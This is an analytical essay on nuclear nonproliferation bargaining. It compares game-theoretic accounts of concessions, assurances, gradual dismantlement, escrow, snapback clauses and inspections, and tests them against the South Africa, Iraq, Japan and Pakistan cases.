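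Some experimental evidence suggests that a record of restraint makes a powerful state easier to trust. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, gave a representative sample of Americans a hypothetical dispute in which China makes demands on the United States. They varied China's power and its past conduct toward states that had complied. Respondents found a more powerful China's threats more believable and its assurances less believable, while a history of restraint made the assurances more believable. The respondents were members of the public imagining a crisis, and the assurance was a promise not to punish, which differs from a promise to keep providing concessions. The finding about power is still a problem for A, because the strength that keeps B from building also gives B more reason to doubt that A will keep its promises.

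Iraq shows what can happen without such a record. Cebul and colleagues cite a complaint by Tariq Aziz, Saddam Hussein's foreign minister, that Iraq could meet 70 percent of the inspectors' demands and still have no guarantee against attack. They argue that Saddam had little reason to comply in 2002–03 if he expected Washington to seek his removal anyway.

Leaders might also lose support at home for breaking a public promise. Some models of assurance depend on this loss, but Cebul and colleagues cite research that questions whether it is large enough to matter. Voters may not mind if their government stops sending money to a foreign rival, and some may have opposed the payments from the start.

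Domestic law can slow the withdrawal of concessions. If Congress repeals a sanctions statute, a president who wants the sanctions back may need another statute or some other legal authority. If the president has only waived the sanctions, the next president can end the waiver alone. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the US Senate, but George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a Senate vote. The legal forms that are hardest to undo are usually the hardest to obtain, so a government in a hurry tends to offer the weaker state forms that are easier to undo.

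Allies help if they supply part of the concession themselves. A cannot cancel another country's fuel shipments and would have to persuade that country to stop them. Allies protect B less when their companies depend on A's banks or markets, because A can then make it too costly for those companies to continue. The allies may also share A's interest in giving less once B is no longer dangerous.

All of these restraints depend on who governs A. A new government may care little about its predecessor's reputation, and may have won office by attacking the deal, as Donald Trump did before withdrawing the United States from the 2015 Iran agreement. The outgoing government can reduce the risk by bringing its opponents into the negotiations or giving them something they want, but it cannot bind them.

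This risk matters much less to B if it can still build. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance in each period that a new government in A will permanently cut the concession to 0.2. If B can still build at a cost of 1, it will do so after the cut, and the smallest payment that keeps it from building beforehand rises only from 0.389 to about 0.41. If B has dismantled past the threshold, it cannot respond to the cut. To accept that position at the outset, it would need about 0.60 in every period before the cut, more than the 0.5 it would get as an armed state. The government that agreed to pay 0.60 would then save 0.40 per period by cutting the concession to 0.2, about twice what it would have saved by breaking the original deal.

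## Do stronger threats and more advanced programs make a deal easier or harder?

In the running example, a believable threat to attack keeps B from building even without concessions. Real threats are much less reliable. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) cites estimates that American threats have succeeded only 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on how researchers counted, and that stronger states in general succeed in 36 percent of their attempts to make another state change course.

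Pauly blames many of these failures on doubts about the promise that a threat implies. Someone who shouts "stop or I'll shoot" is also promising not to shoot a person who stops. In a nuclear dispute, this promise is A's assurance. If B doubts it, B fears that A will impose the sanctions or launch the attack even if B gives way.

B therefore has to compare its chance of being punished if it builds with its chance of being punished if it complies. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that B gains 1.7 from building and would lose a total of 4 if punished, but that punishment would not stop its program. If the chance of punishment is 60 percent when B builds and 10 percent when it complies, building adds 2 to B's expected losses, so B complies. A then recruits allies and passes sanctions laws. The chance of punishment for building rises to 90 percent, but the chance for complying rises to 60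 percent because A can no longer easily call off its partners. Building now adds only 1.2 to B's expected losses, which is less than the 1.7 it gains, so B builds even though A's threat has become more believable.

Pauly calls this trade-off the assurance dilemma. A harsher punishment can partly make up for a weak assurance. If B lost 8 when punished, building would add 2.4 to its expected losses and B would comply again. But if B is equally likely to be punished whether or not it builds, a harsher punishment doesn't help.

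### Why A might punish a B that has complied

State A may never have intended to honor its offer. Japan kept its diplomats negotiating with the United States in 1941 after it had decided on war. A may also see an advantage in hurting a state that has already given way. After Cambodia seized the American ship *Mayaguez* in 1975, Henry Kissinger argued for air strikes as a lesson to others, even once the crew's release was secure.

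Even a sincere A can still punish B for other reasons. Pauly identifies three and proposes a remedy for each. One is that A may have several disputes with B and use the same punishment for all of them. If sanctions punish both a weapons program and human rights abuses, B gets no relief by giving up only the program. Pauly's remedy is for A to attach a separate punishment to each demand, so that B gains something by meeting just one.

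A may also lose control of its own side. Allies and legislators who help make a threat believable often want more from B than A's negotiators do, and some of them can punish B on their own. In 2017, for example, Congress restricted the president's power to lift sanctions on Russia. A can try to win over such spoilers, or keep them out of the talks until it has a deal.

Finally, B's compliance may reveal something that changes A's mind about the deal. If B admits to a secret laboratory, A may conclude that B has been lying for years and cannot be trusted with any deal. A can reduce B's fear of this by telling B what A already knows, so that B can admit that much without making its position worse.

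These remedies use up A's time and political support, and Pauly argues that this makes some of them informative. A government that planned to punish B regardless would have little reason to fight its own legislature over which sanctions it could lift.

### South Africa under two demands at once

From 1975, the United States and others pressed South Africa to sign the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) and open all its nuclear plants to inspection. Many of the same governments were also pressing it to end apartheid. Washington stopped supplying fuel for a South African research reactor and refused to refund money already paid for the fuel.

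In the summer of 1977, Soviet satellites photographed what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert, and the Soviet Union told the United States. The American ambassador warned South Africa of the gravest consequences for relations, and France threatened to cut off fuel for a power station. South African officials denied everything until the Americans produced photographs and map coordinates. President Carter wrote on a memo that the aim was to prevent a test and that the South Africans could lie about their plans if it let them save face. South Africa cancelled a trial of a device that contained no weapons-grade uranium and promised not to develop nuclear explosives.

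The promise was false, so this was less of a success for shared knowledge than it looks. Pauly finds that South African leaders took the American threats seriously but concluded that giving in would bring no relief. Their embassy in Washington reported that American pressure on white-ruled southern Africa had gained a momentum of its own. Andre Buys, an engineer who later led official work on nuclear strategy, recalled thinking: "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty." South Africa completed its first device by the end of 1979.

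The Reagan administration tried to separate the nuclear and anti-apartheid demands, but Congress ended the attempt in 1986 when it overrode Reagan's veto and put both into a single sanctions law. An American envoy told South Africa's foreign minister, Pik Botha, that relief from the broader sanctions would depend on domestic political reform. The sanctions hurt South Africa's economy, which grew by about 1.6 percent a year between 1975 and 1991 while the population grew by 3 percent. But when a cabinet committee reviewed the nuclear program in September 1985, it kept the plan for seven weapons. A separate nuclear bargain would also have had a moral drawback, because it would have meant easing pressure on a government that still practiced apartheid.

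Pauly makes a good case that the two demands undermined each other, but not that South Africa would have given up its weapons if the United States had kept them separate. Botha, who considered speculation about a South African bomb a useful deterrent, told Reagan in 1981 that signing the treaty would end that speculation. Reagan responded by relaxing the nuclear demand as well. South Africa therefore never faced a firm nuclear demand paired with a believable promise of relief, the combination that would have tested the theory.

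F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, gave in to both demands. The United States lifted the 1986 sanctions on July 10, 1991, the day South Africa completed its accession to the NPT. Pauly attributes disarmament mainly to the end of apartheid, including white leaders' unwillingness to leave the bombs to a Black-majority government, rather than to assurance. South African officials still feared confessing. They had watched inspectors at work in Iraq and worried about similar treatment, so De Klerk admitted to the six weapons only in March 1993, after his government had destroyed them.

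### Iraq and the sanctions that did not end

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council tied relief from sanctions to Iraq's disarmament. Saddam Hussein first ordered his scientists to resume work on centrifuges, but then had his banned weapons destroyed. He also tried to hide that some of the programs had ever existed. Hussein Kamil, his son-in-law, told the scientist preparing Iraq's nuclear declaration to include only what outsiders already knew. Tariq Aziz, the foreign minister, thought a fuller admission would give the United States a pretext to attack.

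Recordings of Saddam's meetings, which American forces captured in 2003, give unusually direct evidence of what a threatened leader expected. In August 1991, he told advisers that people wrongly believe they can soften an enemy's blow by acting in a certain way. "The harm won't be less," he said. When his concessions brought no relief, he staged a crisis on the Kuwaiti border in 1994. Kamil defected the next year, and Iraq quickly disclosed much more, assuming Kamil had already told the Americans. By the late 1990s, Saddam described his choice as "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and in 1998 he ended cooperation.

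Iraq cooperated less as its leaders lost hope of relief, which supports Pauly's argument, but the early years fit it less well. Pauly rates the credibility of the American assurance as high in 1991 and medium until 1993, yet while Iraq was making its largest concessions, Saddam was already telling his advisers that compliance would not help. Saddam may have been gambling on relief he thought unlikely, or he may have feared a renewed war enough to act with very little assurance. Later American policy also complicates the case, because by 1998 the Clinton administration had made clear that it wanted Saddam gone, a demand he would have refused however much he trusted its promises.

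Other governments can learn from such cases. The Washington think tank CNAS (2019) argued that the United States had repeatedly punished adversaries that limited their nuclear programs, and that this record would make later U.S. sanctions less effective.

### B's threat and B's promise

B faces a similar difficulty when it demands concessions, because it threatens to build a weapon while promising not to build one if A makes them. Volpe (2015) argues in *Proliferation Persuasion* that the more B does to make the threat believable, the harder it becomes for A to believe the promise. A state with no means of making weapons material has little to threaten with, while one that could finish a bomb in weeks can make a frightening threat, but A may doubt that any concession will stop it from building one.

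Volpe (2018), in *Threatening Proliferation*, argues that B's bargaining position is best when it first acquires the technology to enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium. At that point the threat is real, and B can still reassure A fairly easily, for example by accepting limits on the plant. Later progress brings diminishing returns, because B has to do more to convince A and a mature program is harder to reverse. Volpe calls this the Goldilocks principle.

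As B's program advances, its net gain from a deal, meaning the concessions minus the burden of its reassurances, rises and then falls. Suppose a small first plant lets B obtain concessions worth 2, and accepting inspections reduces its gain by 0.3. With a large plant and a stock of enriched uranium, B might obtain concessions worth 2.5 but have to ship the uranium abroad and dismantle machines, reducing its gain by 1.2. B would then gain 1.7 from the small plant and only 1.3 from the large one, despite the larger concessions.

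Volpe uses Japan in the 1960s as an example of successful bargaining at an early stage. The United States had governed Okinawa since the Second World War, and Japan wanted it back. According to Volpe, Tokyo played up the possibility that it would build nuclear weapons to get the island back. Its promise of restraint was relatively easy to believe because its program was modest and its governing coalitions came to depend on keeping Japan non-nuclear, so a leader who broke the promise would have risked losing office. The American promise to defend Japan also gave Tokyo a continuing reason to keep its promise. Volpe recommends that Washington use concessions to persuade an ally to give up its nuclear ambitions and then maintain its protection of that ally.

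Japan signed the NPT in 1970 and recovered Okinawa in 1972, which fits this account. But the United States had other reasons to return the island. Okinawans were protesting against American rule, and from 1970 either Japan or the United States could end their security treaty on a year's notice. By agreeing to the return, the United States kept its bases and removed a grievance that threatened them. Japan's nuclear potential may have added to the pressure without deciding the outcome. The case also gives only a rough idea of where the peak is. Japan had only laboratory-scale reprocessing at the time and did not start up its first full plant, at Tokai, until 1977.

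Pakistan is harder to fit into this pattern. Volpe counts it among the states that used their nuclear programs as leverage, because it adjusted its ambitions to get more military support from the Carter and Reagan administrations. But Pauly records no nuclear concession from Pakistan under American pressure, and Pakistan went on to build the bomb. It seems to have gotten the support without a believable promise of restraint. Washington also wanted Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, and probably gave much of the support for that reason.

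### Early deals and late deals

Bas and Coe (2018), in *Give peace a (second) chance*, instead expect deals when B's program is rudimentary or when A believes the program is close to success, but not in between.

Their argument builds on an earlier model in which B works toward a weapon and A can see its progress only imperfectly. The program moves by chance through an early stage and then an advanced one. A makes offers and can attack whenever it chooses. Bas and Coe find that without a deal, A keeps watch and attacks only when a weapon seems imminent. Waiting spares A a war over a program that might have stalled anyway, but B may finish before A notices, or A may attack a program that was further from a weapon than it seemed. Offers do not solve the problem in this version, because once B reaches the advanced stage, it accepts whatever A gives and keeps building.

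In their 2018 paper, Bas and Coe find that a deal can replace this contest only if damaging conflict would otherwise follow, since avoiding that conflict gives the two sides a gain to share. A enforces a deal made early in B's program by threatening sanctions, and a late one by threatening immediate attack. A must also offer more in a late deal, because B is giving up a weapon it has nearly finished.

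A deal could fail when B's program is at an intermediate stage, even if it would hold earlier or later. A rudimentary program is far from producing a weapon, so B has little to gain by cheating and sanctions may be enough to deter it. As the program advances, B has more to gain, but A would still rather wait than fight, so only sanctions deter B from cheating. When the program is close to completion, A becomes willing to attack immediately, so B has much more to lose by cheating.

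If B expects a generous late offer, it will refuse an early one and keep working on its program. In the running example, suppose A offers 0.3 per period now, which is worth 3 to B. If B refuses, it gets 0.2 for three periods and then expects a late deal at 0.45 per period, which is worth about 3.82 today. If the extra work and the sanctions reduce that by 0.5, B still gets 3.32, which is more than 3, so it refuses.

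B's refusal depends on its confidence that a late offer will come. If it sees more than about an 18 percent chance that A will attack instead, it takes the early deal. A could also raise its early offer to about 0.35, enough to keep B from accepting and then resuming work. In this arithmetic, A would do better by conceding that much than by waiting for the late deal. But A may hesitate to concede so much to stop a program that might fail on its own. And if both sides expect a late deal to prevent the war, an early deal would prevent less conflict.

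Bas and Coe tested these predictions against the historical record of deals over nuclear programs and report that the record supports them. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* raises a question about how well sanctions could enforce an early deal. It finds that, since the late 1970s, sanctions have deterred states from starting weapons programs but have not stopped programs already under way. A state in an early deal has usually started a program. However, the states that started despite the risk of sanctions were probably those best able to withstand them, so their persistence does not establish that sanctions would fail against a more vulnerable state that had already agreed to stop.

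### Where the theories disagree

The theories give different answers when A becomes more willing to attack and when B's program advances.

| What changes | Spaniel | Pauly | Volpe | Bas and Coe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's threat to attack becomes believable | B does not build, and A pays nothing | B complies only if it also expects A to spare it afterwards | No direct prediction | A can enforce a late deal but still has to pay |
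| B moves from a first enrichment plant to the brink of a weapon | The payment rises as the remaining cost of building falls, until A may prefer to let B build | No direct prediction | B can demand more but gains less after reassuring A | Deals become impossible, then possible again on better terms |

Spaniel and Pauly reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about whether A wants to attack a B that complies. In the running example, if war reduces A's payoff by 0.1 per period, attacking an unarmed B is worth 6 to A, while leaving a compliant B alone with its share of 0.2 is worth 8. A therefore has no wish to attack a compliant B, so its promise not to attack is credible. Pauly objects to this step because A would attack a compliant B too if it gained more than 2 from the war in some other way, such as by replacing B's government.

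Even then, B might not build. If A always noticed the work and stopped it in time, B would lose 1 and gain nothing by building, however little it trusted A. B has a reason to defy A only if it can survive the punishment and has some chance of finishing. Pauly's argument is therefore strongest for sanctions and limited air strikes, and South Africa faced only sanctions. Spaniel's claim holds best when A can see the whole program and destroy it.

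Iraq's experience with Israel met neither of Spaniel's conditions. In the years before Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraqi leaders expected an attack and went ahead with their nuclear program anyway. Afterwards, Saddam gave the program more resources and hid it better. Israel had made no public threat before the strike and offered Iraq no terms, so the episode provides little evidence about assurance. But it suggests that expecting an attack is not enough to stop a state that thinks it can rebuild in secret.

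In Bas and Coe's model, A makes concessions for a late deal even when it could use force to enforce it. In Spaniel's model, A would concede nothing for such a deal. Imperfect information also explains this difference because, as with hidden building, A has to compensate B for giving up a chance of finishing a weapon unnoticed.

Volpe and Bas and Coe disagree partly because they measure different things. The total concession can grow as B approaches a weapon, even as B's gain after its own costs shrinks. But they also disagree about whether B benefits from waiting. Volpe would advise B to bargain as soon as it has its first plant. In Bas and Coe's account, B may do better to continue, because the late deal depends on A's readiness to attack and B does not have to prove its good intentions in the same way. Pauly describes the difficulty this readiness creates. If A's forces are prepared to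 strike at the first sign of cheating, A can enforce a late deal very well, but B has good reason to wonder whether A will wait for such a sign.

Internal records would help most in choosing between Spaniel and Pauly. The useful case would be a hostile B that faced a decisive threat, received no payment, and doubted that A would spare it. If its leaders stopped the program anyway, the threat alone would have been enough. The nearest case in *The Art of Coercion* is Iran's partial retreat in 2003, which Pauly attributes to fear of an American attack. Friendly states are less informative. West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan made nuclear concessions under American pressure, and they had few other disputes with Washington, which made American assurances easy to believe. But complying also kept valuable American support, so payment explains their behavior equally well.

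To choose between Volpe's account and Bas and Coe's, researchers would need to know which offers B refused as well as which deals it signed, and how close A thought B was to a bomb each time. Those beliefs could be badly wrong. Israeli intelligence began to hear of Iraq's secret enrichment work only in 1989, and the Americans discovered its extent after the Gulf War. Iraq's program in 1990 would therefore count as advanced if judged by its real progress, but might not if judged by what Washington believed.

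The number of cases is also small. Pauly counts 21 attempts to stop a nuclear program by threats of sanctions or force, of which 15 (71 percent) produced some concession. That is about twice the rate at which stronger states usually succeed, but the 15 include South Africa's insincere pledges of 1977 and its disarmament after 1989, which had mostly domestic causes. With so few deals, reclassifying two or three from one stage to another could change which theory of timing the record appears to support.

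## Which terms can reassure both sides at once?

After A and B agree on what A will concede, they still have to agree on who delivers first. If the concessions are front-loaded, B receives them before it has shown restraint. This eases B's fear that A will withdraw them, because B already has its reward when it gives up its plants, but it also tempts B to keep the reward and build weapons anyway. Back-loading the concessions until B has shown restraint protects A against this, but B then has to give up its leverage in return for a promise.

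In the running example, the problem is largest if B gives up its option in one step. Suppose B dismantles enough in a single period to raise its rebuild cost from 1 to 2.7, the level at which the option lapses. Under the existing deal, B can expect 0.389 in every period, worth 3.89 today. After dismantling, it can expect only 0.2 in each later period, worth 1.80 today. To leave B no worse off, A must make up the difference at once:

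3.89 − 1.80 = 2.09

The whole prize in that period is only 1, so A cannot pay this out of what the two sides are sharing.

Even if A borrowed the money, one side would have to trust the other for the full amount. If A paid first, B would gain 1.7 by building instead of dismantling, because on top of the payment, building is worth 3.5 to B and dismantling only 1.8. If B dismantled first, A could pay only 0.2 and save 1.89, and B would have no way to respond.

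### Dividing the exchange into steps

Now suppose B raises its rebuild cost over four periods, to 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 2.7. After the first step, B's remaining threat to build is worth 0.333 per period, a present value of 3.00. A therefore owes B 3.89 − 3.00 = 0.89 in the period of that step. The same calculation gives the other payments, and A can afford each one.

| B's rebuild cost | Payment needed | B's gain from building instead, if A pays first | Worth to A of paying in full, if B dismantles first | Worth to A of paying only 0.2, if B dismantles first |
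|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 0.89 | 0.5 | 6.11 | 5.30 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 6.67 | 5.30 |
| 2 to 2.5 | 0.78 | 0.5 | 7.22 | 5.30 |
| 2.5 to 2.7 | 0.42 | 0.2 | 7.78 | 8.00 |

These figures assume that A cannot recover a payment by going to war, and that B expects no more than 0.2 per period from A once A has broken its word.

If A makes its concession first in each step, the steps cut B's gain from cheating from 1.7 to at most 0.5. Even seventeen steps of 0.1 would leave a gain of 0.1, so A would still have to offer B something extra that B could collect only by continuing.

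The exchange is safer in this example if B dismantles first. If A then pays only 0.2, the weapon is still worth more to B than the rebuild cost, so B builds and A ends up with 5.30, less than if it had paid in full. B loses this protection at the last step, when it no longer gains by building and A is 0.22 better off keeping the money. B's safety in the earlier steps also depends on A believing that B would build. If A thinks B is bluffing, it may stop paying sooner.

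In the basic model, A makes no net gain from dismantlement, whichever side goes first. But A may still want irreversible steps, both because it fears hidden building and because they protect it against a fall in the rebuild cost. Suppose cheaper equipment might cut B's rebuild cost by 80 percent. A cost of 1 would fall to 0.2, too low for any deal to work. A cost of 2 would fall only to 0.4, and A could still keep B from building by paying about 0.456 per period.

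### The problem of the last step

Economists have studied this kind of gradual exchange in general terms. In *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, Lockwood and Thomas (2002) suggest that Thomas Schelling may have been the first to see, in 1960, that people who cannot take back what they give tend to give it in small pieces. In their model, two players each choose a level of cooperation in every period and can never lower it. Each player gains when the other raises its level but loses by raising its own. Lockwood and Thomas mention disarmament as an example, because complex weapons may be hard to rebuild.

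Irreversibility helps the players by preventing either from taking back its cooperation, but it also removes the usual punishment for cheating. A player can respond to a cheat only by refusing to go any further. Each step therefore depends on the prospect of more steps. Write π for a player's payoff in one period, with its own level of cooperation first and the other player's second. A player takes the step from cₜ₋₁ to cₜ only if

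π(cₜ₋₁, cₜ)/(1 − δ) ≤ π(cₜ, cₜ) + δπ(cₜ₊₁, cₜ₊₁) + …

The left side is a player's payoff if it stands still while the other moves and neither moves again. The right side is its payoff if it carries on. If cₜ is the final level, the right side is π(cₜ, cₜ) in every period, which is less than the left because the player would make a last concession and get nothing more for it. Neither player would therefore take a last step. If both knew in advance which step was the last, the one before it would become the last, and the exchange would unravel back to the beginning. Lockwood and Thomas prove that cooperation, once begun, must therefore keep rising forever without reaching its limit.

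In one example, each player's payoff is the other player's level of cooperation minus half the square of their own, and the discount factor δ is 0.8. The best common level is 1. The best path the players can sustain starts at 0.4, rises to 0.5, 0.556 and 0.593, and gradually approaches 0.8. They never get close to 1 because another joint step there would bring almost no benefit, while skipping one's own step would still save a noticeable cost. More patient players get closer. When costs and benefits are proportional to the level of cooperation, patient players can approach the best level, but players below a certain degree of patience do not cooperate at all.

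The nuclear case is less symmetrical, because B gives up plants and A mostly gives money, but shrinking steps can help there too. Suppose A pays first in each period, adding a premium to each payment, and B then dismantles enough to close a tenth of the remaining gap between its rebuild cost and 2.7. If the premium is at least 23.5 percent of the step, or 0.04 on the first step of 0.17, B has more to lose in future premiums than it could gain by building. B's rebuild cost gets about halfway to 2.7 in seven periods and 90 percent of the way in 22, but never fully reaches it. Closing half the gap each time would be faster, but the premium would have to be 122 percent of the step. A would agree to either schedule only if the dismantlement was worth the premium to it.

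Real plants cannot be dismantled in ever smaller steps, and a program built around one reactor may allow only one step. A long schedule also leaves more time for either government to change. If the two sides must negotiate each step separately, they get many chances to hold out for better terms, and Fearon expects states that care about the future to do so. A and B can avoid some of these difficulties by not taking the last step, or by giving a third party control over the final payment.

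### Capability under seal

B could stop dismantling when its rebuild cost reaches 2.5. By then A has compensated B for the earlier steps and owes it only 0.222 per period. B's remaining option to rebuild gives it little leverage, but enough to make A keep providing that amount. If B depends on A for larger continuing concessions, it needs to keep more of its capability.

In an earlier version of their paper, Lockwood and Thomas let players reduce their cooperation by a small percentage. This makes cheating more profitable, because a player who cheats can also withdraw some earlier cooperation, but it lets the other player punish more severely. They find that the second effect outweighs the first when the possible reduction is small, so the players can sustain more cooperation than if they could never reduce it. This gives some support to leaving B able to restart its weapons program, but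 restarting a nearly complete program is much more than a small reduction in cooperation.

B can leave its centrifuges in place under inspectors' seals and cameras. If B breaks the seals, A will find out. This eases B's fear of A's withdrawal but leaves A more exposed to pocketing than dismantlement would. The arrangement protects A only if A can respond before B could finish a weapon, and if B has no secret second plant. B's protection can also run out, because sealed machines age and a new government in A may prefer destroying them to granting further concessions to keep them idle.

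### Escrow and custody

A custodian can remove the question of who goes first by holding the payment until B has done the work. This can even solve the single-reactor problem. Suppose A keeps paying B 0.389 per period and also deposits about 0.57 in a fund in each of three periods. In the third period, B destroys the reactor and collects 1.7 from the fund. B does not depend on A's goodwill to be paid, and A's money stays in the fund if B keeps the reactor. Unless the fund earns interest, A loses a little by setting the money aside early.

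Escrow works for money, gold and perhaps fuel, but A cannot deposit a promise not to attack or deliver thirty years of open trade in one day. B also has to believe that the money will be available, which is doubtful if the custodian is a bank that A can sanction. And because the custodian must decide whether B has done what it agreed to do, the two sides may end up disputing the inspection report instead of the payment.

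A third country could hold B's enriched uranium instead of money, under an agreement to return it if A withdraws the concessions and keep it if B starts building. B's rebuild cost would then depend on who broke the deal. Suppose it is 2 while the uranium is abroad and 1 once B gets it back. At a payment of 0.389, B gets 3.89 by complying and only 2.89 by building. A gets 6.11 by paying, but only 5.30 if it cuts the payment and B recovers its uranium and builds. Both sides therefore do better by keeping the deal, whereas without the third country B would be indifferent between complying and building at the same payment.

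This is the most attractive arrangement in the example and perhaps the hardest to carry out. The custodian would have to return bomb material to a state that had just announced that it intended to use it, probably over A's objections. A might block the shipment or persuade the custodian to delay. If B expects this, it will regard the uranium as lost from the day it leaves, and shipping it abroad will only add to B's fear of withdrawal.

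### Snapback for each side

A snapback clause lets A, or a group of states, quickly restore lifted sanctions if they judge B to be in breach. It mainly eases A's fear that B will pocket the concessions and build anyway. If A needs years to rebuild support for sanctions, B can keep collecting concessions while it builds, and A has to offer as much to restrain B as if A had not noticed the work. A fast legal procedure can therefore be worth as much to A as early warning, although it cannot recover money B has already spent.

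B has reason to fear that A will use the clause without good cause, or over a minor breach. Requiring A to get the agreement of other states reduces this danger but makes the clause slower to use. European governments used such a clause against Iran in 2025, so B has to consider A's partners as well as A.

B can ask for an equivalent right to restart specified work if A withdraws its concessions. This right is worth less to B when its rebuild cost is higher. Compared with accepting a cut to 0.2, restarting is worth 1.7 to B at a rebuild cost of 1, but only 0.2 at a cost of 2.5. Two clauses with similar wording can therefore protect the two sides very unequally, because a government can restore sanctions with a signature, while B may need years to replace its machines. Using the clause is also risky for B, because A may call the restart a breach and attack.

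### Assets as hostages

Each side could also leave something valuable where the other can seize or disable it. Suppose B keeps reserves worth 1 in A's banks and will lose them if it builds. This loss adds to the cost of building, so the smallest payment that restrains B falls from 0.389 to 0.278. But A can seize the reserves even if B complies. If A is paying 0.389, it would rather break the deal, because seizing the reserves and letting B build gives it 6.30, compared with 6.11 under the deal. If A is paying 0.278, the deal is worth 7.22 to it, so it does better by leaving the reserves alone.

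The best hostage is worth a lot to its owner and little to whoever holds it, so a factory that needs its owner's parts and engineers is a better choice than cash. If A builds such factories in B, it loses them by withdrawing. This can protect B even after its option to build nuclear weapons has lapsed, provided A would lose more than the 1.89 it saves by cutting the payment to 0.2. Reactors that need A's fuel would create a similar physical tie between the two sides.

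Trade can create these hostages gradually. In a model of trade liberalization, Chisik (1998) finds that partners build up capital that is useful mainly for dealing with each other, which raises the penalty for quitting and allows deeper tariff cuts over time. The relationship has to start slowly because the partners have not yet made those investments. This slow start is a drawback for B, which may have to dismantle its plants in the first years of a deal. Companies that fear the return of sanctions may also refuse to invest, leaving A with nothing to lose by quitting.

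### Guarantors

B may look for a third state to restrain A because A tends to offer little assurance itself. Pauly finds that US National Security Strategy documents since 1987 contain, on average, thirteen times as many threats as assurances that compliance will avert punishment. These documents are written for a broad audience, so they are weak evidence of what negotiators promise in private, but they suggest that Washington gives less thought to assurances than to threats.

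A guarantor that promises to defend B can make pocketing easier. If its involvement raised A's cost of war from 0.1 to 0.2 per period, A could no longer restrain B by threatening to attack and would have to pay B 0.389 instead. The guarantor could avoid this by defending B only while B complies. A could then still threaten B if it was building weapons, but not if it had kept its word. As with snapback, somebody has to judge whether B has complied, and a guarantor that is friendly to B may be slow to find a breach.

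A guarantor could instead promise to replace any concessions that A withdraws. In the example, it would have to give up 0.189 per period after B's option had lapsed. But by then the guarantor may have no more reason to provide the concessions than A does. B is better protected by a state with its own interest in keeping the deal going, such as a neighbor that would profit from the trade. The guarantor must also be strong enough to matter to A, and few states are both that strong and willing to risk a quarrel with A on B's behalf.

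### Inspections that reveal too much

Custodians and guarantors need to know whether B is complying, which usually means inspection. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why even an honest B might object. Inspectors who can establish that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base. A deal must therefore give A enough information to deter B from cheating, but not so much that A would rather attack than comply.

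In their model, B works toward a weapon over many periods. Each period's work costs k and succeeds with probability λ, and A detects unsuccessful work with probability τ. A deal without inspections can hold if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is everything the two sides save by having a deal, so it is the most A can offer as a reward. G is what a finished weapon is worth to B compared with B's payoff after A catches it cheating and ends the deal. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

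With the values of war from the running example, if each period's work costs 0.2 and has a 20 percent chance of success, B expects to spend 1 in total, and A needs at least a 24 percent chance per period of detecting the work. If B's engineers improve and the chance of success rises to 30 percent, that minimum rises to 48 percent. Satellites and spies may not detect the work that reliably, in which case B has to admit inspectors. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned nothing else of military value, some imperfect level of inspection would always be enough.

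Information from inspections also makes war more attractive to A. With a 20 percent chance of success per period, the deal can survive until inspections raise A's chance of winning a war from 70 to about 92 percent. Above that level, no division of the prize satisfies both A, which could attack, and B, which could expel the inspectors and build.

This limit is probably too generous. In the model, B recovers its old military position as soon as it closes its sites to inspectors, but in practice A would keep whatever the inspectors had learned about tunnels and guards. In the original version of the running example, where B can finish a weapon in one period, A would be willing to attack a new program if its chance of winning rose permanently from 70 to just over 73 percent. B would then lose its option to build a weapon, and A could withdraw its concessions without fighting.

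B's refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence that it is hiding a weapons program. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that, without a deal, B would keep its sites closed even if everyone knew it was building weapons, just to avoid giving A an advantage in war.

Iraq's behavior after the Gulf War fits this explanation. Its Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing banned weapons programs and protecting Saddam Hussein, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without learning about his security. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, report that almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved palaces or the security office. Senior American officials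 took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that the 2003 war would have been avoided without this conflict between transparency and security. That is doubtful, because by 1998 Washington wanted Saddam gone whatever the inspectors found. They also cite the Iraq Survey Group as proof that inspectors could have settled the question at modest cost. But the group searched Iraq after the invasion, with more freedom than a sitting government would be likely to allow.

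Negotiators can sometimes reduce the problem by limiting what inspectors see. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later concluded that they could not accept such inspections at their own sites either. In the next round of talks, they proposed access to only one missile factory, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was banned without recording details of other missiles. Soviet leaders had also decided that their generals mainly feared exposing incompetence. The two sides signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987.

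The Soviet change of mind followed Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty caused by leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control between rivals possible. New leaders can threaten an existing deal, but they may also accept inspections that their predecessors refused.

The safest places to inspect are usually the plants that make bomb material. They are large, few in number and slow to produce anything useful, and B may keep few other secrets there. Work on the weapon itself is much harder to monitor, since B could do it at any of its military bases and disguise it as tests of ordinary explosives. If B's plants also house missile work or belong to its security services, A may learn too much even from inspections limited to nuclear material.

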